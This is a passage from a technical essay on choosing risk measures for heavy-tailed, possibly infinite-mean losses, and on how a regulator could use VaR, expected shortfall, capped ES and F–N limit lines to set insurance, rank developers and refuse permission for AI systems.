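| C | $80 million to $133 million | 0 |
| D | $56 million to $80 million | 0 |
| E | $42.3 million to $56 million | $42.3 million |

Entities A to D each pay something in only 1% of years, so they need no capital. Entity E pays more than $42.3 million in only 1% of years, so the five together hold $42.3 million instead of $316 million. The total loss is the same as before, but it now exceeds the capital once in 20 years instead of once in 100. In the worst 1% of years, entity A owes at least $274 million and has no capital to pay it.

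No other division among five entities gives a lower sum of VaRs. However the firm divides the loss, each entity's share exceeds its 99% VaR with probability at most 1%, so the probability that at least one share does is at most 5%. When none does, the whole loss is at most the sum of the five VaRs. That sum is therefore at least the 95% VaR of the whole loss.

Embrechts and colleagues prove the general result in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*. If n holders must each hold VaR, at levels p₁ to pₙ, the lowest possible total is the VaR of the whole loss at level

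1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)],

provided that the sum in brackets is below 1. The result does not require a finite mean. For RVaR, the lowest total is the bound given earlier, which the ten subsidiaries reached when they cut their requirement from $286 million to $93 million. ES leaves out no part of the tail, so dividing a loss cannot reduce the total ES when every holder uses the same level. If the loss has an infinite mean, at least one holder's ES is infinite.

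With 20 entities at 99%, the firm needs only the 80% VaR, which is $7.5 million. With 100 entities, the requirement has no lower limit. Each of 99 entities can promise to cover the loss in its own separate 1% event and also pay an enormous sum to the hundredth entity in that event. The 99 entities' VaRs stay at zero or below, while the hundredth receives the sum in 99% of years, so its VaR can be made arbitrarily negative.

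Changing the definition of the quantile does not necessarily remove the problem. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) extends the result to quantiles that allow for doubt about the probabilities. The holders' lowest total is then another quantile of the same kind, or minus infinity. In *Lambda Value-at-Risk under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2025), which studies a generalisation of VaR, the best division again splits up the tail.

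A supervisor might recognise these arrangements by their odd payments. Entity C pays up to $91 million when the total loss is just under $133 million, and nothing when the loss is larger. Under some conditions on the total loss, *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) shows that a comonotonic division, in which no share falls as the total loss rises, is never optimal when three or more holders use VaR. A rule requiring comonotonic shares would prevent the saving, because VaR is additive for such shares and the requirements would again total $316 million. However, the rule would also forbid some ordinary specialisation, such as insuring earthquakes in one company and floods in another.

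A requirement for the group as a whole is simpler, because the VaR of the group's combined loss is $316 million whichever entity bears which part. Embrechts and colleagues conclude that a VaR-based system must restrict how a firm can break itself up. But a group requirement is harder to apply when the subsidiaries are in different countries under different supervisors, and it does not cover unrelated firms that share a loss by contract.

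Firms without a common owner can also reach such a division. Embrechts and colleagues model a market in which each firm minimises its own VaR plus what it pays others to take on losses, and can bear any share of the total loss, from none to all. If five firms use a 99% VaR and the chance of any loss is at most 5%, the same division is an equilibrium. The price of passing on the loss is then zero, because no firm needs capital for its share and so none will pay to transfer it. In another version of the model, the firms also care about their expected losses. If the total loss has an infinite mean, at least one firm's expected loss is infinite. This ought to deter that firm's owners, but may not if they have limited liability, since they can lose only what they invested.

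### Risk-taking under a limit

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) study how a VaR limit affects a risk-averse investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth. The market is complete, meaning that the investor can insure against any outcome at some price. The limit requires final wealth to stay above a fixed floor with at least a given probability, such as 99%.

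The investor insures against moderate losses, so that wealth stays at the floor, and leaves the worst 1% of cases uninsured because they cost the most to insure. To pay for the insurance, the investor accepts less wealth in every uninsured case, including the worst 1%, so large losses are larger than they would be without the limit. In one of Basak and Shapiro's numerical settings, the investor has logarithmic utility and a floor of 90% of initial wealth. By their formula, the limit lowers wealth in the worst 1% of cases by about 11%.

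They propose limiting the expected shortfall of wealth below the floor instead, with each outcome weighted by what it costs to insure. This differs from ES because the floor is a fixed amount rather than a quantile. Under this limit, the investor partly insures the worst cases, and losses there are smaller than with no limit. Final wealth cannot be negative in the model, so it excludes infinite-mean losses. If the shortfall had an infinite mean under the market's pricing weights, it would exceed any finite limit of this kind.

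An ES limit can also fail, according to *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017). The trader in their model cares little about how large a very bad loss is, because of either temperament or limited liability. Armstrong and Brigo too assume a complete market, and they also assume that the price of insurance against an event, relative to the event's probability, rises without limit for the worst events. Under these assumptions, an ES limit does not lower the highest expected utility the trader can approach.

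Their proof uses a position that gains k in almost every case and loses a huge amount L in an event of tiny probability a. The trader sells insurance against the event and uses the premium to buy the gain. If M is the largest 99% ES allowed, the position is within the limit when

a(L + k) ≤ 0.01 × (M + k).

The rarer the event, the larger L can be. Suppose buyers pay R dollars of premium per dollar of expected payout. Ignoring interest, the trader can then finance any gain k up to 0.01 × R × (M + k). If R is 100 or more, every k meets this condition, so the ES limit does not restrict the gain.

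At lower prices the limit does restrict this strategy. With R = 10, the gain can be at most a ninth of M. A 99% VaR limit does not restrict it at any positive price, because it ignores losses in an event with a probability below 1%. The theorem therefore does not make VaR and ES equivalent in practice. Armstrong and Brigo illustrate the theorem with the Black–Scholes model of share prices. In that model, if the share's expected excess return is 0.4 times its volatility, R reaches 100 over one year only for events with a probability below 10^(−30).

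Still, R depends on the probability the firm's model gives the event. If the true R is 10 but the model understates that probability tenfold, the trader can meet the ES limit as though R were 100. Such errors are easy to make for events beyond the data. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), a follow-up, calls market completeness the original result's most significant assumption, but concludes that ES does not fail simply because the market is idealised.

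Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting the expected value of a penalty that grows faster than the loss, such as the square of the loss. They show that such a limit can restrain a trader with limited liability in reasonable markets. For a loss with an infinite mean, though, the expected penalty is infinite, just as ES is.

### Consistent enforcement against catastrophe

The main argument for tolerating these omissions comes from Kou, Peng and Heyde (2013), in *External Risk Measures and Basel Accords*. They distinguish internal risk measures, which a firm uses for its own managers and shareholders, from external ones, which a regulator imposes on every firm. They argue that an external measure has to work like a law. From legal realism, the view that legal decisions depend more on what judges actually do than on the written rules, they conclude that a good law is one that different judges will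 apply in much the same way.

For example, American highway officials recommend setting the speed limit near the 85th percentile of the speeds drivers choose on an open road. They can measure that percentile anywhere without a theory of driving, and a few extremely fast drivers barely affect it.

In banking, two firms with the same portfolio may use different internal models, both approved by the regulator. Kou and colleagues say that the two should hold almost the same capital, because otherwise the rule is unfair and a firm can cut its requirement by choosing a convenient model or manipulating its data. The data are often not enough to show which model is right. Even 5,000 daily losses, about 20 years' worth, may not distinguish an exponential tail from a power-law one. Kou and colleagues compare four distributions with the same mean and variance and find that ES at 99.6% varies between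 them by 1.44 standard deviations, while median shortfall varies by 0.75. They recommend median shortfall and give a second robust example, which is RVaR under another name, between levels such as 99% and 99.9%.

This argument is stronger when the mean may be infinite, because one model can give a finite ES and another an infinite ES even if both fit the data equally well. But it supports quantiles only at levels that can be estimated from the data, since two firms that fit different tails can also report very different VaRs at 99.9%.

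The speed-limit comparison is also weak because speed limits have evidence behind them that VaR lacks. Kou and colleagues cite studies which found that crash rates are lowest at around the 85th percentile of speed, so there is evidence that the rule produces good results as well as consistent ones. There is no comparable evidence that catastrophes do the least harm when firms hold capital equal to their 99% VaR. A regulator also needs more than consistency between firms with the same portfolio, because firms choose their portfolios after seeing the rule. Embrechts and colleagues make this point in their work on optimisation, where they argue against using VaR in regulation.

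The basic objection to quantile and range measures is that a rule meant to guard against catastrophic losses should not ignore them. Mao and Wang (2019), in *Risk Aversion in Regulatory Capital Principles*, argue for measures that favour prudent decisions, and show that this property is equivalent to a requirement about expected social impact. The property also implies that replacing a loss with its mean cannot raise the measured risk. Together with monotonicity, this makes every such measure infinite for a non-negative loss with an infinite mean. The principle therefore cannot give a finite capital requirement where the objection matters most.

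Kou and colleagues are probably right about the capital figure, since firms will dispute or exploit a number that depends on guesses about the extreme tail. But their argument does not justify leaving the extreme tail unregulated. A firm that holds $316 million and one that holds $5.6 billion would both fail after a trillion-dollar loss. To control such losses, regulators need rules about what firms may do and how much liability they may take on, which a capital requirement based on VaR or RVaR does not provide.

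## Which measures a regulator could use for AI losses

No finite law-invariant measure satisfies all four of Artzner's coherence axioms for an infinite-mean loss, so a regulator who models AI losses this way has no usable coherent measure. Coherence in the everyday sense matters more here. A regulator applies a measure coherently if developers with the same risk get the same answer, the regulator can enforce that answer, and no developer can benefit by making its losses worse.

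Whether a measure gives sensible decisions depends on what the regulator has to decide. There are at least four possible tasks: setting minimum capital or insurance, ranking developers or systems, limiting acceptable risk, and refusing permission. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines thresholds for acceptable risk by the likelihood and severity of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the criteria used in practice for frontier AI are mostly capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger safety measures. A law that uses capability thresholds, or that only requires developers to carry insurance, does not specify a risk measure. It is unclear whether any current law or bill does.

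### What is known about the tail

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the tail index α for AI losses, so an infinite mean is a hypothesis that a regulator might adopt rather than an empirical finding.

Recent evidence points to larger losses but doesn't show how fast their probability falls as they get larger. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though it describes the data as too noisy for strong conclusions. Over a similar period, the worst incidents became more costly. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements by its AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The paper concludes that losses from AI agents "could become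 heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest ones. This is a weaker claim than an infinite mean, because a Pareto loss with α = 1.6 is heavy-tailed but has a finite mean.

More than 80% of AI deployments reportedly rely on three providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build products on. A fault in one model could therefore hit thousands of insured firms at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged this concentration to be the clearest new problem for insurers. Their criteria for an insurable risk include independent losses and a bounded maximum loss. Shared models undermine independence, but they do not by themselves produce an infinite mean. For example, if a fault costs 10,000 customers at most $1 million each,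 the total loss cannot exceed $10 billion, so its mean is finite.

Among losses with measured tails, cyber losses are probably the closest to AI losses. Chen and Wang report estimates of α between 0.6 and 0.7. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, identified more than 150 multi-victim events in insurance claims from 2020–2024. They found that each tenfold increase in event size goes with a five- to sevenfold drop in probability. If these are exceedance probabilities, α lies between 0.70 and 0.85. They also forecast that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those years will occur about once in 206 years. If the biggest event was a one-in-five-year event, this forecast implies an α of 0.81, which is within that range.

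However, Henderson and colleagues measured the size of events by the number of victims, not by money. If larger events cost less per victim, α is higher for the monetary loss than for the number of victims. They estimate the one-in-206-year loss at $100 billion to $250 billion, which they call catastrophic but not extraordinary compared with other lines of insurance.

Without data on AI losses, an analyst has to borrow a distribution or ask experts. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) does both. In one example, an AI-driven warehouse robot usually performs like an older machine, but with a small probability ε the outcome comes from a generalised Pareto tail. Experts choose ε and the tail's shape, and their choice of shape can determine whether ES is finite. If they choose a shape with α of 1 or less, ES is infinite however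 small ε is, while the 99% VaR hardly changes as long as ε is far below 1%.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from detailed stories of catastrophes that have not happened. One group writes a scenario, insurance underwriters estimate its probability and cost, and the process repeats with new scenarios. The model for US insurers' estimates is a government exercise about a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The paper then multiplies the frequency of catastrophes by their mean severity. It assumes that this mean is finite, so its framework excludes infinite-mean losses.

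Their estimates would not reveal an infinite mean, because sample averages are always finite. The same is true of the ES at the 80% level that *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) calculates from data in a proposal for insuring AI agents.

### Whether the infinite mean is only apparent

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the true loss distribution has an upper bound and a finite mean, because a bank cannot lose more than it is worth. The data look like a sample from an infinite-mean distribution only because the bound lies far beyond any recorded loss.

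Their method removes the bound, fits the tail and then restores the bound. For a loss Y between a lower bound L and an upper bound H, they define

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

Z is almost equal to Y when Y is far below H, and it grows without limit as Y approaches H. The distribution of Z is called the dual distribution. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto tail to Z, which may have an infinite mean, and then reverses the formula to obtain the VaR and ES of Y, which are both finite.

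Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to Moscadelli's estimates for banks, with H set at 100 billion. For trading and sales, the 99% ES was almost nine times Moscadelli's median shortfall. For corporate finance, halving H reduced the 99% ES by 13% and VaR by less than 0.01%. In another test, they drew 1,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 0.8 and a very high upper bound. The true mean was 5,940 and the sample average was 3,516, but their method gave 5,922. The analyst in this test knew the true bound, which a regulator of AI would not know.

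In the running example, with α = 0.8 and a minimum of $1 million, the method gives a 99% ES of $6.0 billion when H is $1 trillion and $10.3 billion when H is $10 trillion. Capping the loss at the same amounts gives $6.7 billion and $11.3 billion. The ES depends much more on the value of H than on whether the bound is smooth or a plain cap.

The argument seems right for a bank's own losses. But Cirillo and Taleb say they leave out losses that spread from the bank to the rest of the system, and an AI regulator is mostly concerned with harm to other people. They also note that their method rescales tail risk to the size of the firm, which would be perverse for a regulator. In the standing example, if each developer's loss is capped at what the developer is worth, a developer worth $100 billion has a 99% ES of $3.7 billion, and one worth $1 billion has an ES of $726 million for the same hazard.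 The poorer developer would hold less capital because its victims would bear more of the harm.

A regulator who wants a finite ES should therefore use one cap M for all developers, based on the total harm. *On the Shadow Moments of Apparently Infinite-Mean Phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2018) extends the dual distribution to any loss with a very wide but bounded range, so M need not be a firm's value. But the total harm has no obvious bound below the value of everything people own. Trout and colleagues put US losses at roughly $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and $20 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic. Using these amounts for M gives a 99% ES of $4.2 billion and $13.2 billion respectively. M also depends on which harms are counted, since Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars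 of output.

### Minimum capital and insurance

VaR has a clear meaning when it sets a compulsory amount of cover. If the developer in the standing example must carry cover equal to its 99% VaR of $316 million, victims are paid in full in all but one year in a hundred. The 99% median shortfall equals the 99.5% VaR, which is $752 million, so cover of that amount pays victims in full in all but one year in two hundred.

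The RVaR between 99% and 99.9% is $1,094 million. A loss exceeds that amount about once in 270 years, but the public can't tell this from the two published levels. A regulator who wanted this much cover could instead require the 99.6% VaR and state directly how often losses would exceed it.

Developers could still report inconsistent figures under any of these measures, as banks did under the operational-risk rules. The regulator should therefore prescribe the tail index for each class of system, or at least a narrow range for it. It should also apply the capital requirement to a developer's whole group, so that the developer cannot hold less capital by dividing a loss among subsidiaries.

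The ES of a capped loss is more useful to whoever pays for the rare, large losses. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above. An insurer that covers losses in the standing example up to $50 billion faces a 99% ES of $3.1 billion, ten times the 99% VaR. The cap M has a definite meaning here because it is the policy limit.

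Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents with one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the firms it covers. He would exclude routine risks and forbid pure captives, insurers that a firm owns to insure itself. One of his reasons is that a developer with too few assets to pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent it. A VaR requirement at 99% does little to change this, because the developer's liability still ends far below the largest losses. Whatever measure the regulator uses to set the minimum, a specialised insurer could do more by inspecting developers and refusing to cover careless ones.

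### Ranking developers and systems

Suppose a second developer's loss is Pareto with α = 0.9 and a minimum of $3 million. Its 99% VaR is $500 million, which makes the second developer riskier by that measure than the one in the standing example. If both losses are capped at $100 billion, the second developer also has the higher 99% ES, at $4.0 billion against $3.7 billion. If the cap is $1 trillion, the second developer has the lower ES, at $6.2 billion against $6.7 billion.

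Neither order is a mistake, because the second developer is more likely to cause a loss of a few billion dollars and the first is more likely to cause one of a trillion. A single number cannot show this difference, and uncapped ES cannot rank the developers because it is infinite for both. If the regulator needs a ranking, for example to decide whom to inspect first, the ES of a capped loss is probably the best of the candidates because it counts every loss up to M and still counts larger ones as M. The regulator should fix M before seeing the results and treat two developers as tied if a plausible change in M reverses their order.

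### A limit for every size of loss

Safety regulators for chemical plants and dams have long had to judge accidents that range from one death to thousands. They often use an F–N curve, which shows the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. A limit line sets the highest frequency allowed at each N. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form as

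P(n or more deaths) ≤ C/n^s,

where C sets the height of the line and s its slope on logarithmic axes. The chapter calls a slope of 1 risk neutral and a slope of 2 risk averse. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has C = 0.001 and s = 2, so ten or more deaths may occur with a probability of at most one in 100,000 a year, and 100 or more with at most one in 10 million. The line is not an automatic verdict. Authorities must give reasons if they accept an installation that crosses it, and must still justify the risk of one that does not.

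For monetary losses, a line with slope 1 requires P(X > x) ≤ C/x for every amount x, which is equivalent to requiring VaR at every level p to be at most C/(1 − p). The line therefore restricts all of the worst 1% of cases, which a VaR limit at 99% leaves unrestricted.

The slope of 1 corresponds to a tail index of 1. For a Pareto loss with minimum 1, x × P(X > x) equals x^(1 − α). As x grows, this product falls if α is above 1, stays constant if α is 1, and rises without limit if α is below 1. Every Pareto loss with α below 1 therefore exceeds every line of slope 1 at some size, however large C is. A loss with α = 1 can lie exactly on the line, yet its mean is also infinite. To guarantee a finite mean, the regulator would need a slope above 1 or a maximum loss.

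With C = $10 million, the line allows a 1% annual chance of a loss above $1 billion, a 0.01% chance of one above $100 billion and a 0.001% chance of one above $1 trillion. The loss in the standing example stays below this line up to $100 billion and exceeds it beyond that. A Pareto loss with the same minimum and α = 0.99 exceeds it only above an absurd 10^106 dollars. The line therefore needs a cut-off, such as $1 trillion, above which it does not apply. TU Delft's general form also allows cut-offs.

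Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. The conclusions are unreasonable because they depend only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. Suppose one developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss and otherwise causes none, while another has a Pareto loss with α = 1 and a minimum of $10 million. Both just meet the line with C = $10 million, but the first has an expected loss of $10 million a year and the second has an infinite expected loss.

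*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses two systems to summarise the argument that these lines are inconsistent. One system kills ten people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01. Each just meets a limit of 1/n on the yearly frequency of accidents with at least n deaths. If a regulator judges the systems together, the limit should be 2/n. Accidents with at least ten deaths then have a frequency of 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, and those with at least 100 have 0.01 against 0.02. Both kinds of accident could become 80% more frequent and the pair would still pass, although each system would fail alone.

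Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the expected harm. This works well when the expected harm is finite, but it can't distinguish between systems when every system's expected harm is infinite. A regulator who caps the harm can use their rule, but must choose the cap M. Without a cap, the regulator can still use the limit line, and can reduce its faults by deciding in advance which systems to judge together.

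A simple option is for the regulator to set a line for the whole industry, which caps the chance of a loss above x at C/x, and divide C among the developers. If ten developers each have a line with C = $1 million, the chance that at least one of them causes a loss above x is at most $10 million/x, whether or not their losses are independent. But this bound does not cover their combined loss. A fault in a shared foundation model could cause ten losses of $20 billion each, or $200 billion in total, even if every developer met its limit on the chance of a $20 billion loss. The regulator should therefore count such a fault as one event and also apply a line to the model's provider.

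The scenarios of Carpenter and colleagues could supply the points of the curve. For each loss x, the regulator would add up the estimated frequencies of all scenarios that cost at least x, without needing a mean severity. Scenarios that nobody has imagined would be missing, so the curve would probably be too low. A developer that fails on the imagined scenarios fails the test, but one that passes may still be too dangerous.

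*Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (2024) describes one formal way to turn a limit line into a single number. Its benchmark-loss VaR is the largest amount by which VaR exceeds a benchmark at any level. In the standing example, with the line above as the benchmark and a cut-off at the 99.999% level, it is $778 billion. The developer would need that much cash to bring its loss down to the line, so the line is a poor basis for a capital requirement.

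*Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) introduced another generalisation, Lambda VaR, in which the confidence level varies with the size of the loss. *On the properties of the Lambda value at risk* (2016) notes that it is monotone but not cash-additive, positively homogeneous or subadditive. According to *Lambda Rényi entropic value-at-risk* (2026), it is elicitable if the confidence level falls as losses grow. This result does not apply to a limit line, which needs a higher confidence level for larger losses.

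### Refusing permission

A regulator could treat an infinite ES as a reason to refuse permission. Carpenter and colleagues define a related idea, the red line event, as one whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. If the event's cost has an infinite mean, any probability above zero is enough to cross the regulator's threshold.

The rule would depend on whether α is above 1, which is very hard to establish. A developer would have an incentive to argue that it is, and a regulator could rarely use the data to disprove this. The rule also ignores scale, so it would forbid a small trial as well as a worldwide release. It would forbid much ordinary use of computers if applied consistently to the cyber estimates that Chen and Wang report.

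Expert panels make the problem worse. If nine underwriters give distributions with a finite mean and the tenth gives one with an infinite mean, the average of all ten distributions has an infinite mean, even if the tenth has very little weight. A single forecaster could therefore make uncapped ES infinite, which is an extreme case of Carpenter and colleagues' worry that overanxious forecasters could inflate the estimated cost of a catastrophe.

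An infinite ES is better used as a warning to the regulator to examine the tail before relying on any capital figure. A breach of a limit line is a better ground for refusal, because it shows the size of loss at which the risk is too high, and therefore what the developer has to change. The table compares the candidates, with amounts in millions of dollars for the standing example.

| Measure | Value | Minimum cover | Ranking | Limit on risk | Refusal |
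|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | 316 | Clear meaning | At one level only | One point on the curve | Needs a separate ceiling |
| Median shortfall at 99% | 752 | Clear meaning, as VaR at 99.5% | At one level only | One point on the curve | Needs a separate ceiling |
| RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | 1,094 | Usable, but hard to explain | Ignores losses above 99.9% | Weak | Needs a separate ceiling |
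| ES at 99%, loss capped at $1 trillion | 6,660 | Suits a payer with that limit | Best, if M is fixed in advance | Limits an average, not each size | Needs a separate ceiling |
| ES at 99%, no cap | infinite | None | Ties all such losses | Fails every limit | Turns on whether α is above 1 |
| Limit line, C = $10 million, up to $1 trillion | fails above $100 billion | Poor | Crude | Best | Best |

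### One developer under each rule

A hypothetical developer's AI agents handle payments and scheduling for thousands of businesses. The yearly harm has a Pareto tail. Claims records fix its 95% VaR at $42.3 million but are compatible with any α from 0.7 to 1.2. Amounts in the next table are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise.

| Measure | α = 0.7 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
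| VaR at 99% | 422 | 316 | 253 | 162 |
| Median shortfall at 99% | 1,135 | 752 | 546 | 288 |
| RVaR from 99% to 99.9% | 1,839 | 1,094 | 737 | 344 |
| ES at 99%, loss capped at $1 trillion | 13,479 | 6,660 | 3,513 | 829 |
| ES at 99%, no cap | infinite | infinite | infinite | 970 |
| Size at which the loss breaks the limit line | $7.5 billion | $100 billion | $236 trillion | never |

The regulator can set minimum cover cautiously, because the highest 99% VaR is 2.6 times the lowest. A rule that assumes α = 0.7 for every developer of this kind would require $422 million and would not be far out if the true index were 0.9. The highest capped ES is 16 times the lowest, so the choice of figure is much more open to dispute.

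Deciding whether to grant permission is harder because the result depends on α, which cannot be determined precisely enough from the records. With a cut-off at $1 trillion, the developer meets the limit line if α is 0.9 or 1.2 but fails if it is 0.7 or 0.8. At α = 0.8, the yearly chance of a loss above $1 trillion is 1.6 in 100,000, while the line allows 1 in 100,000. To meet the line, the developer would have to cut that chance by 37%, or by 77% if α is 0.7.

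A regulator could not confirm such a reduction from claims data, but it could check specific changes, such as keeping the agents out of systems whose failure would spread, or running different customers on different foundation models so that one fault cannot affect them all. The calculation shows which losses the changes must prevent, but evidence that they work has to come from engineering tests and scenarios.

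If the regulator permits the system as it stands, it must also decide who pays for which losses. Trout and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which private insurance pays first, then an industry mutual and investors, then the government. For example, if α is 0.8, the developer's insurer might pay the first $316 million of a loss, a mutual the next part up to $50 billion, and the government the rest up to $1 trillion. The expected annual payments would then be $11.8 million for the insurer, $27.7 million for the mutual and $35.7 million for the government.

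Cover equal to the 99% VaR thus accounts for 16% of the expected harm below $1 trillion. The government's share is the largest, although its layer pays only about once in 5,700 years. If the developer pays no fee for that layer, it receives a subsidy that does not appear in any capital requirement. A fair fee is hard to set because the expected payment is $15 million a year if α is 0.9 and $86 million if α is 0.7. At α = 0.8, raising the government's limit from $1 trillion to $10 trillion increases the expected annual payment from $35.7 million to $82 million.
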